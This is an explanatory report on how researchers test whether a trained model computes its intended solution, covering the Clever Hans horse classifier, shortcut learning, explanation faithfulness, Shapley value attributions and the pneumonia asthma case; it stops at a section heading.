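# Checking whether a trained model computes the intended solution

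## The model, its explanation and the intended solution

A trained model is a computer program whose behaviour comes from examples. Engineers choose a general form for the program, collect examples of the task with the right answers, and run an optimisation procedure that adjusts the program's internal numbers until its answers fit. The trained model may use the method its makers intended or another that fits the examples equally well, and testing it on more examples of the same kind often doesn't show which. To find out, researchers have to study how the model computes its answers and compare that with the intended method.

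The standard illustration is a classifier of photographs. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared two models on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs in twenty classes. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017), a tutorial review, retells the case. One model was a deep neural network, and the other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that condenses small patches of a picture into one long list of numbers and takes a weighted sum of them. The two scored almost the same on the class "horse". Average precision, which is high when a model ranks the true horse pictures above the rest, was 81.60% for the network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector model.

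Bach and colleagues then traced each model's score back to the pixels that had contributed to it. These pixels lay on the horse for the network, but mostly on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner for the Fisher vector model. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, confirmed the Fisher vector model's reliance on the tag by editing the pictures. Cutting the tag out of horse photographs sharply lowered that model's score for "horse" and left the network's almost unchanged. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector model's classification from "car" to "horse". The test score did not reveal this problem, because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures and had the same tags.

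The usual retelling slightly oversimplifies the case. Only about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag, and when Lapuschkin and colleagues sorted the evidence for the whole class, they found that the classifier used four strategies: a horse with its rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag's position in upright pictures, and its position in wide ones. Some of these were closer than others to what the classifier's makers wanted. The neural network also relied on an unintended cue in some aeroplane pictures, the padding that the software adds at the borders to make an image square.

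Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs using pictures in which a translucent watermark appeared mostly on dogs, equally on both, or not at all. Five common methods for tracing a score back to pixels highlighted the watermark in all three cases. Whether a test picture had a watermark accounted for more than 45% of the variation in how much importance that area received, while whether the watermark had predicted the class during training accounted for at most 3%. A highlighted tag is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the tag. The horse finding still holds because cutting and pasting the tag changed the model's answer.

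Researchers call this "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse in Berlin that appeared to do arithmetic by tapping its hoof. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) recounts that a commission of experts had apparently vouched for the horse before Pfungst reported, in 1911, that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. The horse had been reading the questioner's posture. *Model Science* (2025) cites findings that models trained without labelled answers also behave this way, grouping images by stray features such as text logos.

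### What a trained network is

*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) defines a model as a fixed function $f_\theta(x)$ that takes a measurement $x$ and returns a prediction, where the parameters $\theta$ have already been fixed by earlier data. By this definition, Newton's law of gravity is a model with one fitted parameter, the gravitational constant. A neural network is also a model, but it may have millions or billions of parameters, and its form is flexible enough to approximate very large classes of functions. This flexibility is useful when nobody knows the right formula, but it also means that many different functions fit the same finite set of examples.

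The units of a network are its neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function:

$$a_k = \sigma\Big(\sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

The result $a_k$ is the neuron's activation. Neurons sit in layers, each of which takes the previous layer's activations as its input. The weights are fixed after training, while the activations change with every input. Transformers, the network design behind language models, also have attention heads, which compute how much information each word or piece of a word should receive from other positions in the text. Gambhir and colleagues caution that it remains unclear how well explanations of a model's reasoning read directly from these attention patterns reflect its computation.

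Someone who has the network's files can read every weight, record every activation and change any of them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare this to being a physicist who could measure and move every atom. But this access doesn't provide an explanation, short enough for a person to understand, of what all the network's calculations do together.

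### Three things to compare

Such an account is a *mechanistic explanation*, which describes the steps inside the model that lead from input to output. For the Fisher vector classifier, it would describe how the model condenses patches of the picture into a list of numbers, then computes a weighted sum in which patches around the tag count heavily towards "horse".

A *domain interpretation* is an account of what the model's outputs or parts mean in the subject being modeled. For example, a person might take a high score to mean "there is a horse in this picture", and a physicist interprets the constant in Newton's law as the strength of gravity.

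The *intended solution* is the rule, law or procedure that the people who set the task want the model to follow. Here they wanted the model to answer "yes" when the picture contains a horse, and to base that answer on the horse itself. The tag rule is a shortcut, meaning a rule that scores well on data like the training data but fails on other data.

Understanding how a model computes its output doesn't always tell us what the computation means in terms of its subject. Gambhir and colleagues give the example of the formulas that astronomers use for the density of dark matter halos, the clouds of unseen matter around galaxies. Anyone can see how such a formula turns its parameters into a curve, but nobody can derive its particular shape from physics. The horse classifier had the opposite problem. The reading "this is a horse" was right for most of the test pictures but described the computation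 badly. An explanation of the computation also describes the subject only if its parts correspond to things in the subject, and ordinary training doesn't guarantee that they will.

Intended solutions also differ in how much they specify. Nobody can write down the procedure by which people recognise horses, so the makers of a horse classifier can state little more than which answers are right and which evidence should not count. Arithmetic, by contrast, has a step-by-step textbook procedure. The kind of task determines how much a model must share with the intended solution to count as following it.

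### Same outputs, same quantities, same steps

Someone who reports that a network "has learned addition" could mean any of three things, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the next.

To add 457 and 248, the school method works from right to left. The 7 and 8 make 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. Then 5, 4 and the carried 1 make 10, so we write 0 and carry 1. Finally, 4, 2 and the carried 1 make 7, which gives 705. A stored table of every sum of two three-digit numbers would also return 705. The table and the school method *agree in their outputs* over that whole range, though the table contains no carried digits. For two four-digit numbers, the school method still works, but the table has no entry.

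A third adder, of a kind that chip designers use for speed, computes each carry directly from the digits, without waiting for the carry before it. A 1 goes into the hundreds column if the tens digits add up to 10 or more, or if they add up to 9 and the units digits add up to 10 or more. This adder *represents the same quantities* as the school method, since it computes every carried digit, but it does not *carry out the same steps*. Suppose we change the carry into the tens column from 1 to 0 while both are adding 457 + 248. In the school method, the tens column now comes to 9, nothing passes to the hundreds, and the answer is 695. The third adder has already computed its hundreds carry from the original digits, so it returns 795.

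The claim about quantities needs a standard for when activations represent something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use Jacqueline Harding's, which has three conditions. For a carried digit, the first is that the activations hold enough information about the carry for a small separate model to read it from them. The second is that the network uses that information, so that removing it makes the answers worse. The third is that the activations can misrepresent the carry. If a researcher copies in activations from a sum with a carry while the network is working on a sum without one, the network should answer as though there were a carry. Holding the information is a weak requirement by itself, because the input digits determine the carry. Any layer that preserves the digits therefore holds information about the carry, whether or not the rest of the network uses it.

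### Matching the outputs and matching the steps

A proposed explanation of a model can also match the model's outputs without matching how the model computes them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say an explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it yields the same outputs as the model, and *explanatory faithfulness* if it also matches the model's intermediate steps. In their definition, an explanation $E$ of a model $M$ gives intermediate activations $s_i$ for each layer $i$, and is explanatorily faithful to the extent that these closely match the model's own activations $x_i$ on inputs from some distribution $D$.

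By this standard, the school method is a perfect behavioural account of the fast adder but a faulty explanatory one, because it computes the hundreds carry one stage later than the adder does. The paper places the requirement at the middle of the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for studying any information-processing machine: what it computes and why, what algorithm it uses, and what physical machinery carries it out. Two adders can be identical at the top level but use different algorithms.

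In the definition, "to the extent that" makes faithfulness a matter of degree. How close the match must be depends on what the explanation is for; someone who must guarantee a safety-critical system needs a closer match than someone who wants a rough means of steering it. The phrase "on inputs from $D$" limits the result to the cases examined. An explanation that fits the horse classifier on pictures without tags might leave out the tag entirely and still score well. Matching numbers layer by layer is also a little weaker than matching causes, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the explanation's causal structure should follow the model's at every stage.

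Their approach rests on the contestable assumption that a trained network contains one idealised explanation of its own behaviour for researchers to uncover. They argue that this explanation is unique, but allow that some networks may have memorised answers or may rely on a collection of unreliable rules of thumb, in which case the true explanation would be long and not very enlightening. If two different accounts matched the activations equally well, the definition would provide no basis for choosing between them.

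Faithfulness in both senses is a relation between an explanation and a model, not the intended solution. A faithful explanation of the horse classifier has to mention the copyright tag, and an explanation in terms of manes and legs would be unfaithful even if it sounded better. Anyone who wants to show that a model computes the intended solution therefore has to compare the explanation with both the model and the intended solution. The comparison with the model is easy to skip when the explanation already resembles a textbook solution.

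### Two words with opposite meanings

Much of the literature calls these matters "interpretability" and "explainability", but uses the two terms in contradictory ways. For Gambhir and colleagues, interpretability concerns a model's structure and inner workings, and explainability concerns how these connect to scientific knowledge. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards institute is now revising, reverses the terms, using explainability for a system's mechanisms and interpretability for what its outputs mean given its purpose. Rogha's *Explain to Decide* (2023) uses the terms as NIST does, with explainability answering "how?" and interpretability answering "why?".

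Because the definitions clash, the sentence "this model is interpretable but not explainable" can be read in two ways. A reader of Gambhir and colleagues would conclude that the model's workings are clear but their scientific meaning is not, while a reader of NIST would conclude that its outputs make sense but its workings are unknown. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) says this confusion does harm when developers document their validation evidence and when a clinical or regulatory reviewer asks what a claim about a model means. In *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed fifteen people from companies and universities who work on explaining language software, and found no consensus on what explainability means. Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still found the terminology inconsistent in October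 2026.

From here on, this report uses "interpretability" and "explainability" only in titles, quotations and "mechanistic interpretability", the established name of the field that studies networks' internal steps. "Mechanistic explanation" covers what Gambhir and colleagues call interpretability and NIST calls explainability. "Domain interpretation" covers what Gambhir and colleagues call explainability and NIST calls interpretability. "Faithful" without a qualifier has the stronger sense, that the explanation matches what the model does internally as well as what it outputs.

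## When an explanation of the computation also describes the domain

Gambhir and colleagues distinguish mechanistic explanation from domain interpretation. In their account, a researcher first asks whether it is possible to read off what a model or its parts do, and roughly how the output depends on the inputs and parameters. Once that mechanistic explanation is in hand, the researcher asks whether the fitted parameters, or functions of them, can be matched to existing knowledge of the subject, which would give a domain interpretation.

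The structural question can be answered without any data. Newton's law is equally easy to follow whether the gravitational constant has its measured value or equals 1, and its form alone is enough to predict closed orbits. The question about scientific content makes sense only when there is something to compare the model with, such as an older theory or a set of measurements.

A model can have a readable structure, scientific content, both or neither. Newtonian gravity has both, and so may a small decision tree or a simple linear model. Models with a readable structure but no scientific content are fairly common. For instance, a researcher can see which patterns an image network's filters respond to without being able to connect them to anything in physics. Proprietary language models have neither property for outsiders, who cannot inspect them. Gambhir and colleagues also put AlphaFold,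 the protein-structure predictor, in this group. This is an odd choice, because in a footnote they explain its predictions by a biological fact that its designers built in, namely that parts of a protein that sit close together have correlated histories of mutation.

They argue that the remaining combination, scientific meaning without a readable structure, generally does not exist, because nobody can match a component to a physical quantity before finding the component. They consider two apparent exceptions. A very long calculation in the theory of the strong nuclear force may involve integrals that nobody can follow, but physicists can still identify how the result scales with the strength of the force. Physicists can also test how a network trained as a fast substitute for a simulation responds to noise and behaves in limiting cases, even if the network is opaque. They argue that in both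 examples someone has already understood part of the model.

The argument is sound, but it proves less than it seems to, because Gambhir and colleagues count knowing how a model behaves outwardly as partly knowing its structure. Physicists can interpret the outputs of a well-tested model that replaces a simulation without any account of its internal steps, but they need one to interpret the model's parts. Even if a network correctly predicts when a ball will land, nobody can say that it computes with velocities until they have found the velocities inside it.

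### A condition for agreement

We can write down what it takes for an account of the steps to describe the subject as well. Let $h$ be the model's internal state at some point in the computation, and let $t$ be a translation from internal states to quantities in the subject. The explanation describes the domain if

$$t(\text{model step}(h)) = \text{domain step}(t(h))$$

throughout the domain of validity, which is the range of cases over which the intended solution holds. In words, we can let the model take a step and then translate, or translate first and then apply the subject's own rule, and the result is the same.

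A ball falling in a vacuum near the ground speeds up by 9.8 metres per second every second, so the domain step is $v \to v + 9.8$. Suppose a network stores a number $h$ that is twice the speed, and adds 19.6 to it for each second. With $t(h) = h/2$, translating and then taking the domain step gives $h/2 + 9.8$. Taking the network's step and then translating gives $(h + 19.6)/2$, which is the same, so the condition holds at every speed. The network's number doesn't have to be in metres per second, because the translation converts the units.

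Suppose that every ball in the training data started from rest and fell for at most five seconds, and that the network caps $h$ at 100. The highest speed in the data is 49 metres per second, where $h$ is 98, so the cap has no effect on the training data. After six seconds, the law gives 58.8 metres per second and the network gives 50. An explanation of this network that mentions the cap is complete and correct, but the condition fails because the law still holds at six seconds.

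The translation $t$ also has to be simple, and researchers should choose it before testing, or else $t$ could do the physics calculation instead of the network. For example, a network that only stored the starting speed and counted the seconds would satisfy the condition if $t$ multiplied the count by 9.8 and added the starting speed, even though the network itself never computed a later speed. Researchers can also test the condition more strictly by changing the internal state and checking whether the condition still holds.

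### Same steps, other valid steps, and mismatches

A network that meets the condition for the procedure its makers intended follows the same steps, but a network may instead meet the condition for a different, equally valid procedure. For example, the speed of a ball dropped from rest can be found without the second-by-second rule, using the distance $d$ it has fallen, because conservation of energy gives $v = \sqrt{2 \times 9.8 \times d}$. After one second, the ball has fallen 4.9 metres, and both methods give a speed of 9.8 metres per second. Like the fast adder, a network that used the energy formula would fail a step-by-step comparison with the intended procedure but would still be right wherever the law holds.

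The network with the ceiling is worse because it agrees with the law only on data like the training data. McCormick (2026) argues in *Position* that scientists should expect this problem when they train models on many indirect measurements. Many incompatible mechanisms produce essentially the same relationships within the range of the data, so neither accurate predictions nor a coherent explanation is enough to show that a model has found the real mechanism.

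So far the intended solution has been right. Sometimes it is wrong, or nobody knows it, and then a mismatch may be a discovery. Gambhir and colleagues imagine a program that searches for simple formulas and, given data on gravity, returns the potential

$$V(r) = -\frac{GMm}{r} + \frac{\alpha}{r^3}$$

A physicist from before the 1920s would recognise Newton's term but have no explanation for the other one. They couldn't tell from the formula alone whether the program measures simplicity badly, the model deserves less trust, or Newton's theory is incomplete. General relativity does add a term of that form to the effective potential of an orbiting body.

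Gambhir and colleagues therefore want researchers to decide in advance which results would make them reject a model, look for a bug or claim a discovery, much as experimenters blind their analyses. This applies to welcome results too, because finding that a model relies on the expected inputs shows only that it is consistent with expectations. Discoveries that come from explaining a model still seem to be rare. Physicists have learned a good deal with the help of machine learning, but Gambhir and colleagues answer "not yet" to the question of whether explained models have taught high-energy physics anything new.

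### Two inputs that always agree

A complete explanation of a model's computation can still get the domain wrong, even when the model has only two weights. Suppose the true rule is $y = x_1$, and a second input $x_2$ equals $x_1$ in every training example. Any model $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ whose weights add up to 1 then fits the data exactly. A common training penalty favours weights with a small sum of squares, so it selects $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$.

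Anyone can use the formula to predict every output of this model. But at $x_1 = 10$ and $x_2 = 0$ the model outputs 5, while the true rule gives 10. Weights of 3 and −2 fit the training data equally well and would give 30.

Whether this matters depends on the domain of validity. If a program always copies one temperature reading into both input columns, the inputs never differ and the split is harmless. If the inputs come from two thermometers, the model will give wrong answers when one of them breaks. The training data look identical in both cases, so only someone who knows where the readings came from can tell which case applies.

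### Crediting the model or the data

The same example helps to explain a long dispute about attributions, which are scores for how much each input contributed to an output. Many researchers compute Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a group's winnings fairly among its members. Let $v(S)$ be the model's expected output when we know only the inputs in the set $S$. An input's Shapley value is the change in $v$ when that input joins the known ones, averaged over every order in which the inputs could join.

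The dispute is about what to assume for the inputs we don't know. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) compares two options. *Interventional* Shapley values vary the unknown inputs independently of the known ones. *Observational* Shapley values keep the correlations in the data, so learning one input changes what we expect of the others.

For the correct model, $f = x_1$, with both inputs equal to 10 and both averages equal to 0, the two methods differ only when we know $x_2$ alone. If the inputs vary independently, knowing $x_2$ gives no information about $x_1$, so the expected output stays at 0. If we keep the correlation, $x_1$ must also be 10, and so must the output.

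| Known inputs | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, observational |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ only | 10 | 10 |
| $x_2$ only | 0 | 10 |
| both | 10 | 10 |
| **Attributions to $(x_1, x_2)$** | **(10, 0)** | **(5, 5)** |

In the observational column, whichever input comes first raises the expected output from 0 to 10, and the other adds nothing. Each input comes first in half of the orders, so each receives 5.

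Both methods assign (5, 5) to the shortcut $0.5x_1 + 0.5x_2$, so observational values cannot distinguish it from the correct model. Observational values are the same for all pairs of weights that add up to 1, because these models all give the same outputs when the inputs agree. Interventional values, $(10w_1, 10w_2)$, do distinguish these models, but computing them requires running the model on pairs of inputs that never occur together.

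Researchers have objected to both methods on these grounds. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, reports that Janzing and colleagues reject observational values because using them confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues, who work on risk management, object that interventional values depend on the model's output where there are no data and give implausibly large scores to highly correlated inputs. *Interpreting Parton Distributions with Shapley Values* (2026) raises a related problem in particle physics. The widely used SHAP approximation assumes that inputs are independent, but in that field they are usually strongly correlated.

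Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on whether we want to describe the model or the data. To illustrate the first aim, they trained a model on records from the lending site LendingClub to predict which borrowers would default. They ranked each applicant's features by each kind of attribution, then set them to the average one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted risk fell much further when they followed the interventional ranking. This result was nearly guaranteed, because in a model that adds up weighted features, the interventional value $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$ is exactly how much the total falls when feature $i$ moves to its average $\mu_i$. But interventional values are the right kind of information for a rejected applicant who wants to know what would change the lender's decision.

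A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response has little interest in any one model. Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients, chose 40 of 1,000 genes at random, and simulated a drug response by adding up the activity of those 40 plus some noise. They then fitted a model with Lasso, a method that tends to keep only a few genes from each correlated group. Observational values recovered more of the 40 genes than interventional values did, because they also assigned importance to genes that the model had dropped. But interventional values did about as well when they fitted the model with Elastic Net, which spreads weight over correlated genes. This approach took seconds, while preparing the observational calculation took six hours.

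Observational Shapley values can give credit to an input that the model never receives. Chen and colleagues used health survey data on 25,535 people to fit a model that predicts five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. They left out body mass index, but it still came out as important because it is correlated with the other features. Such a result can alert people to a model that depends indirectly on something its makers deliberately excluded, but it would mislead anyone who took it as a description of the computation. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* sensibly asks authors to state which kind of Shapley value they have computed.

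### A transparent model of pneumonia

A well-known medical case from the 1990s has the same structure, with more at stake. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a project to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. One model consisted of readable rules, one of which linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Without hospital care, they would have been at much higher risk.

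The project's neural networks were its most accurate models, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma rule, and they worried about similar rules that nobody had noticed. The philosopher Emily Sullivan (2022), in *How Values Shape the Machine Learning Opacity Problem*, points out that the researchers inferred the networks' asthma rule from the readable model, and she knows of no attempt to check the networks for it.

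Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the records of 14,199 of these patients with a newer kind of model. It gives each of 46 features its own curve or weight, adds ten terms for pairs of features, and sums everything into a risk score, so a doctor can inspect every part. It was the most accurate of the five methods they compared. Its AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient who died a higher risk score than a random survivor, was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression. This model, too, associated asthma with lower risk. It also treated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as protective, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care was again the reason.

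The explanation a doctor can read from this model is faithful to its computation but misleading about medicine. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that their models accurately explain their own predictions but still rely on correlation. Transparency helped them find the fault, and they could repair it by deleting the asthma term or redrawing it by hand. But the correction had to come from medical knowledge, because records of treated patients don't include how those patients would have fared without treatment.

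In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) added that the unrepaired model is a good one for health insurers. An insurer needs to predict deaths under the care that patients receive, and under that care patients with asthma do die less often. A hospital deciding whom to admit needs to know the risk without that care. The model therefore matches the insurer's intended solution but not the hospital's, because its score correctly estimates the risk under the usual treatment but not the risk if a patient is sent home.

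Caruana also advises researchers to leave suspicious features in the model during training and edit them afterwards. If they removed asthma beforehand, the terms for correlated features could absorb part of its effect, and the pattern would be harder to find.

### Is opacity the obstacle?

If a fully transparent model can mislead, opacity may not be the main obstacle to learning about the world from a model. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that the main obstacle is instead *link uncertainty*, a lack of scientific and empirical evidence connecting the model to the phenomenon.

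Sullivan illustrates this with Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Two kinds of counters sit on a grid, and a counter moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. After several rounds the board is segregated. The rules are clear, but at first they showed only how segregation *could* arise from individual preferences. Explaining why real neighbourhoods are segregated also required evidence that such preferences influence where people move, and limited evidence for this came only years later. The details of the implementation make no difference, so the simulation can run in any programming language or with coins on a checkerboard. Similarly, a climate model that needs factorials can compute them in either of two standard ways, and a climate scientist doesn't need to know which.

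Critics have replied that we know what a hidden factorial routine computes because we can define a factorial in one line, but that nobody can give such a definition for a network that recognises handwritten digits. There are about $10^{236}$ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, and people have labelled only a minute fraction of them, so we cannot write down the correct function. The function that the network actually computes is too complicated to state usefully. The comparison with Schelling fails for a similar reason, since Schelling chose the rules of the simulation, while a network's rules come from training. The critics accept that an opaque network can provide understanding in a weak sense, but deny that it lets us explain why something happens.

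The pneumonia case partly supports both sides. Anyone could read the asthma rule, but understanding what it meant required outside knowledge about intensive care, as Sullivan's account would predict. Yet the researchers noticed the rule because they could read it. Sullivan also allows, in discussing the case, that opacity becomes a greater barrier when link uncertainty is high.

Jensen (2026) makes a different criticism in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, arguing that Sullivan overstates how much machine-learning models explain. Jensen compares them to phenomenological models, such as the density formulas for dark matter halos, which summarise observed regularities without deriving them from a mechanism. Such models already have an empirical basis, but we don't know the causal mechanism behind the dependencies they have found. Jensen calls this *mechanism uncertainty*. It describes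 the asthma case better than link uncertainty does, because the dependence between asthma and survival was real, and the danger came from not knowing that intensive care had produced it.

*Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* (2026) also compares machine-learning models to phenomenological ones, and argues that how people build machine-learning models depends little on the theory of the subject. If that is right, we have little reason to expect a trained model to represent the theory's quantities by default.

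### Inferring facts about the world from a model

Scientists may still be able to learn from a model whose parts have no clear meaning. *Scientific Inference with Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) sets out the conditions for doing so. It distinguishes an auditor, who distrusts the model and checks it against known answers or standards, from a scientist, who has come to trust the model and wants to learn from it. Every part of a traditional scientific model stands for something, so a scientist can learn about the world by examining the parts. The individual weights of a neural network generally don't stand for anything, so Freiesleben and colleagues propose treating the whole function as representing the phenomenon.

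One example relates students' mathematics grades to their Portuguese grades, both on a scale from 0 to 20. A straight-line model associates each extra point in Portuguese with 0.77 extra points in mathematics. A neural network that also receives the other information about each student reduces the average squared error from 16.0 to 8.9, but none of its weights corresponds to the 0.77.

To get an answer from the network, the researcher begins by writing the question as a mathematical quantity. Here it is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p]$, the expected mathematics grade $Y$ given the Portuguese grade $X_p$. The researcher then checks that an ideal model, one with the smallest possible expected error, could answer the question, perhaps with some added knowledge of how the inputs are distributed. If even the ideal model could not, there is no point in asking the real one. When training minimises squared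 error, the ideal model $m$ gives the expected grade for each full set of inputs $X$. Averaging over the inputs other than the Portuguese grade, written $X_{-p}$, gives the answer:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X_p] = \mathbb{E}_{X_{-p} \mid X_p}\big[m(X) \mid X_p\big]$$

The remaining conditions are needed because nobody has an ideal model or unlimited data. The calculation must be continuous, so that a nearly ideal model gives a nearly correct answer. The researcher also needs a way to estimate the average from the available data, and a measure of uncertainty that covers errors in both the estimate and the model. In the example, the answer is reliable only for Portuguese grades between 8 and 17. Even in that range, the error bars assume that the learning method would find the ideal model on average over many training sets, an assumption nobody can test.

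The average in this formula runs over students who have the Portuguese grade in question, so it keeps the correlations in the data, as observational Shapley values do. In the two-input example, the same calculation would show that $x_2$ predicts $y$ perfectly, and it would show this for every model whose weights add up to 1. An auditor therefore couldn't use it to tell those models apart. This is an advantage for a scientist, since the conclusion doesn't depend on which of the models training produced.

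The method can establish associations, but not causes unless the researcher adds further assumptions. Applied to the pneumonia records, it could show that patients with asthma died less often, but not what would happen to them at home, because even an ideal model of those records would not contain the answer. The project filled this gap with an assumption, quoted by Sullivan, that a patient with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home, but this was false for patients with asthma.

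## Stating the intended solution and testing the model's outputs against it

The unrepaired pneumonia model suits an insurer but not a hospital, because the two want answers to different questions. Anyone checking a model therefore has to start by writing down the intended solution. They need to decide whether they want a function (the right output for each input, however the model gets there), a law relating particular quantities, or a step-by-step procedure. They also need to state where the solution should hold, which differences between inputs should not matter, and which other rules would fit the training data just as well.

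| | Adding whole numbers | Telling stars from moons in pictures | Predicting a planet's next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended solution | The school method (a procedure) | The right label for each shape (a function) | Newton's law of gravity (a law) |
| Domain of validity | Numbers of any length | Shapes of any size, anywhere in the picture | Any masses and distances, as long as speeds are far below that of light and gravity is weak |
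| Should not matter | The order of the two numbers | Size and position | The date on which the observations begin |
| A rival rule | A stored table of sums up to 999 + 999 | Counting white pixels | Continuing the ellipse that fits the past positions |

The choice in the top row determines what a model must do to pass. The fast adder described earlier is correct if its makers want only a function that gives the right sums, but not if they want the school method. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) uses the word "contract" for an explicit statement of expected behaviour that a test could prove false. "The model understands gravity" is too vague to be a contract, but "the predicted force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles" is precise enough.

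The bottom row is the hardest to fill in, because people tend to think only of solutions like their own. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) recounts an experiment in which rats, which see colour poorly, seemed to navigate a maze by the colours of its walls but were actually using the smell of the paint.

### Why ordinary test data cannot expose a shortcut

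Geirhos and colleagues sort the rules a network could learn into nested groups. Only some possible rules fit the training data. Some of those overfit, meaning they fail on new examples of the same kind. The rest pass the ordinary test, and they include both the intended solution and the shortcuts. Shortcuts fail only on data that differ systematically from the training data.

To illustrate this, they trained a small network on pictures of stars and moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The stars also had more white pixels. At least three rules therefore fit the data, based on shape, number of white pixels or position. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when position no longer predicted the shape, so it had learned the position rule. The network's design contributed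 to this result, because a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, could not have learned that rule.

Wen, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Fighting Fire with Fire*, put the definition in symbols. Let $L_{\text{in}}(f)$ be the average error of a rule $f$ on data like the training data, and $L_{\text{out}}(f)$ its average error on different data for which the intended solution $f^*$ still holds. A shortcut $f_s$ satisfies

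$$L_{\text{in}}(f_s) \approx L_{\text{in}}(f^*), \qquad L_{\text{out}}(f_s) \gg L_{\text{out}}(f^*)$$

Researchers usually split one collection of examples at random into a training set and a test set, so the test set measures only $L_{\text{in}}$. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of $L_{\text{in}}$ but no information about $L_{\text{out}}$. Dagaev, Roads and colleagues (2021), in *A Too-Good-to-be-True Prior to Reduce Shortcut Reliance*, point out that a test set from the same source is enough to measure overfitting but not the harm from a shortcut, which depends on data that nobody has collected yet.

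Wen and colleagues describe a shortcut of this kind in self-driving cars that learn by imitating recorded human drivers. People drive smoothly, so a driver's action is nearly always the same as the one just before. A network that sees the recent past can score very well by repeating the last action. On the road, such a car stops at a red light and stays there when the light turns green.

### Inputs on which the rules disagree

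To tell rival rules apart, a researcher needs inputs for which they give different answers. Two pictures are enough for the three rules about stars and moons:

| Test picture | Shape rule | White-pixel rule | Position rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small star, top left | star | moon | moon |
| Large moon, top left | moon | star | moon |

Each rule gives a different pair of answers. A real test would use many pictures of each kind and report the score for each kind separately, because an overall score of 50% could come from the position rule or from guessing. A perfect score would rule out only the two alternative rules in the table. A network that answered "star" whenever it found a straight edge would also get a perfect score, but it would misclassify a star with rounded sides.

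When the candidate rules are numerical, the inputs that distinguish them often lie outside the training range. Wen and colleagues use the functions $f_1(x) = 1.5x^5 + 2x$ and $f_2(x) = 1.5x^4 + 2x$. Between 0 and 1 the functions differ by at most about 0.12, which is close to the size of the random noise in the data, but at $x = 2$ they equal 52 and 28. Wen and colleagues trained small networks on 1,000 noisy points from $f_1$ between 0 and 1, then tested them between 1 and 2. A network that received only $x$ matched neither function, with a typical error of 18.1 against $f_1$ and 8.8 against $f_2$. A network that also received $x^5$ matched $f_1$, with an error of 0.24. One that received $x^4$ instead matched $f_2$, with an error of 0.26, even though all its training data came from $f_1$. All three networks fitted the training range about equally well, so the extra input determined which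 function they learned.

Geirhos and colleagues set three conditions for a good out-of-distribution test. The data must differ clearly from the training data, the intended solution must still give a definite answer, and most current models should do poorly. The third condition is useful for choosing a public benchmark, but it doesn't affect whether a test separates two rules. The second matters more, because a network's response to a picture of white noise can't be right or wrong. A picture with conflicting cues, such as a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, does have a definite answer. People go by shape and answer "cat", while standard image networks have tended to go by texture and answer "elephant".

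When researchers suspect that a model relies on a particular cue, they can vary that cue directly. Dagaev and colleagues added a small coloured line to 30% of the training pictures, red for one class and blue for the other. They then built three test sets, in which the line matched the class as in training, was absent, or indicated the wrong class. The last set is the most informative because a network that follows the line will do worse on it than on the set without the line, while a network that ignores the line should do equally well on all three.

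Dagaev and colleagues also propose a warning sign for when nobody suspects a particular shortcut. If a very simple model trained on the same data does almost as well as the large network, the data may contain a shortcut. They tested this on pictures of handwritten digits in which the colour indicated the digit. The large network scored 99.9%, and the simple model came within 3 percentage points of that. On digits without the colour cue, the large network scored only 38.4%. This sign is less useful in physics or arithmetic, where the intended solution may itself be simple.

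### Models with equal scores can behave differently

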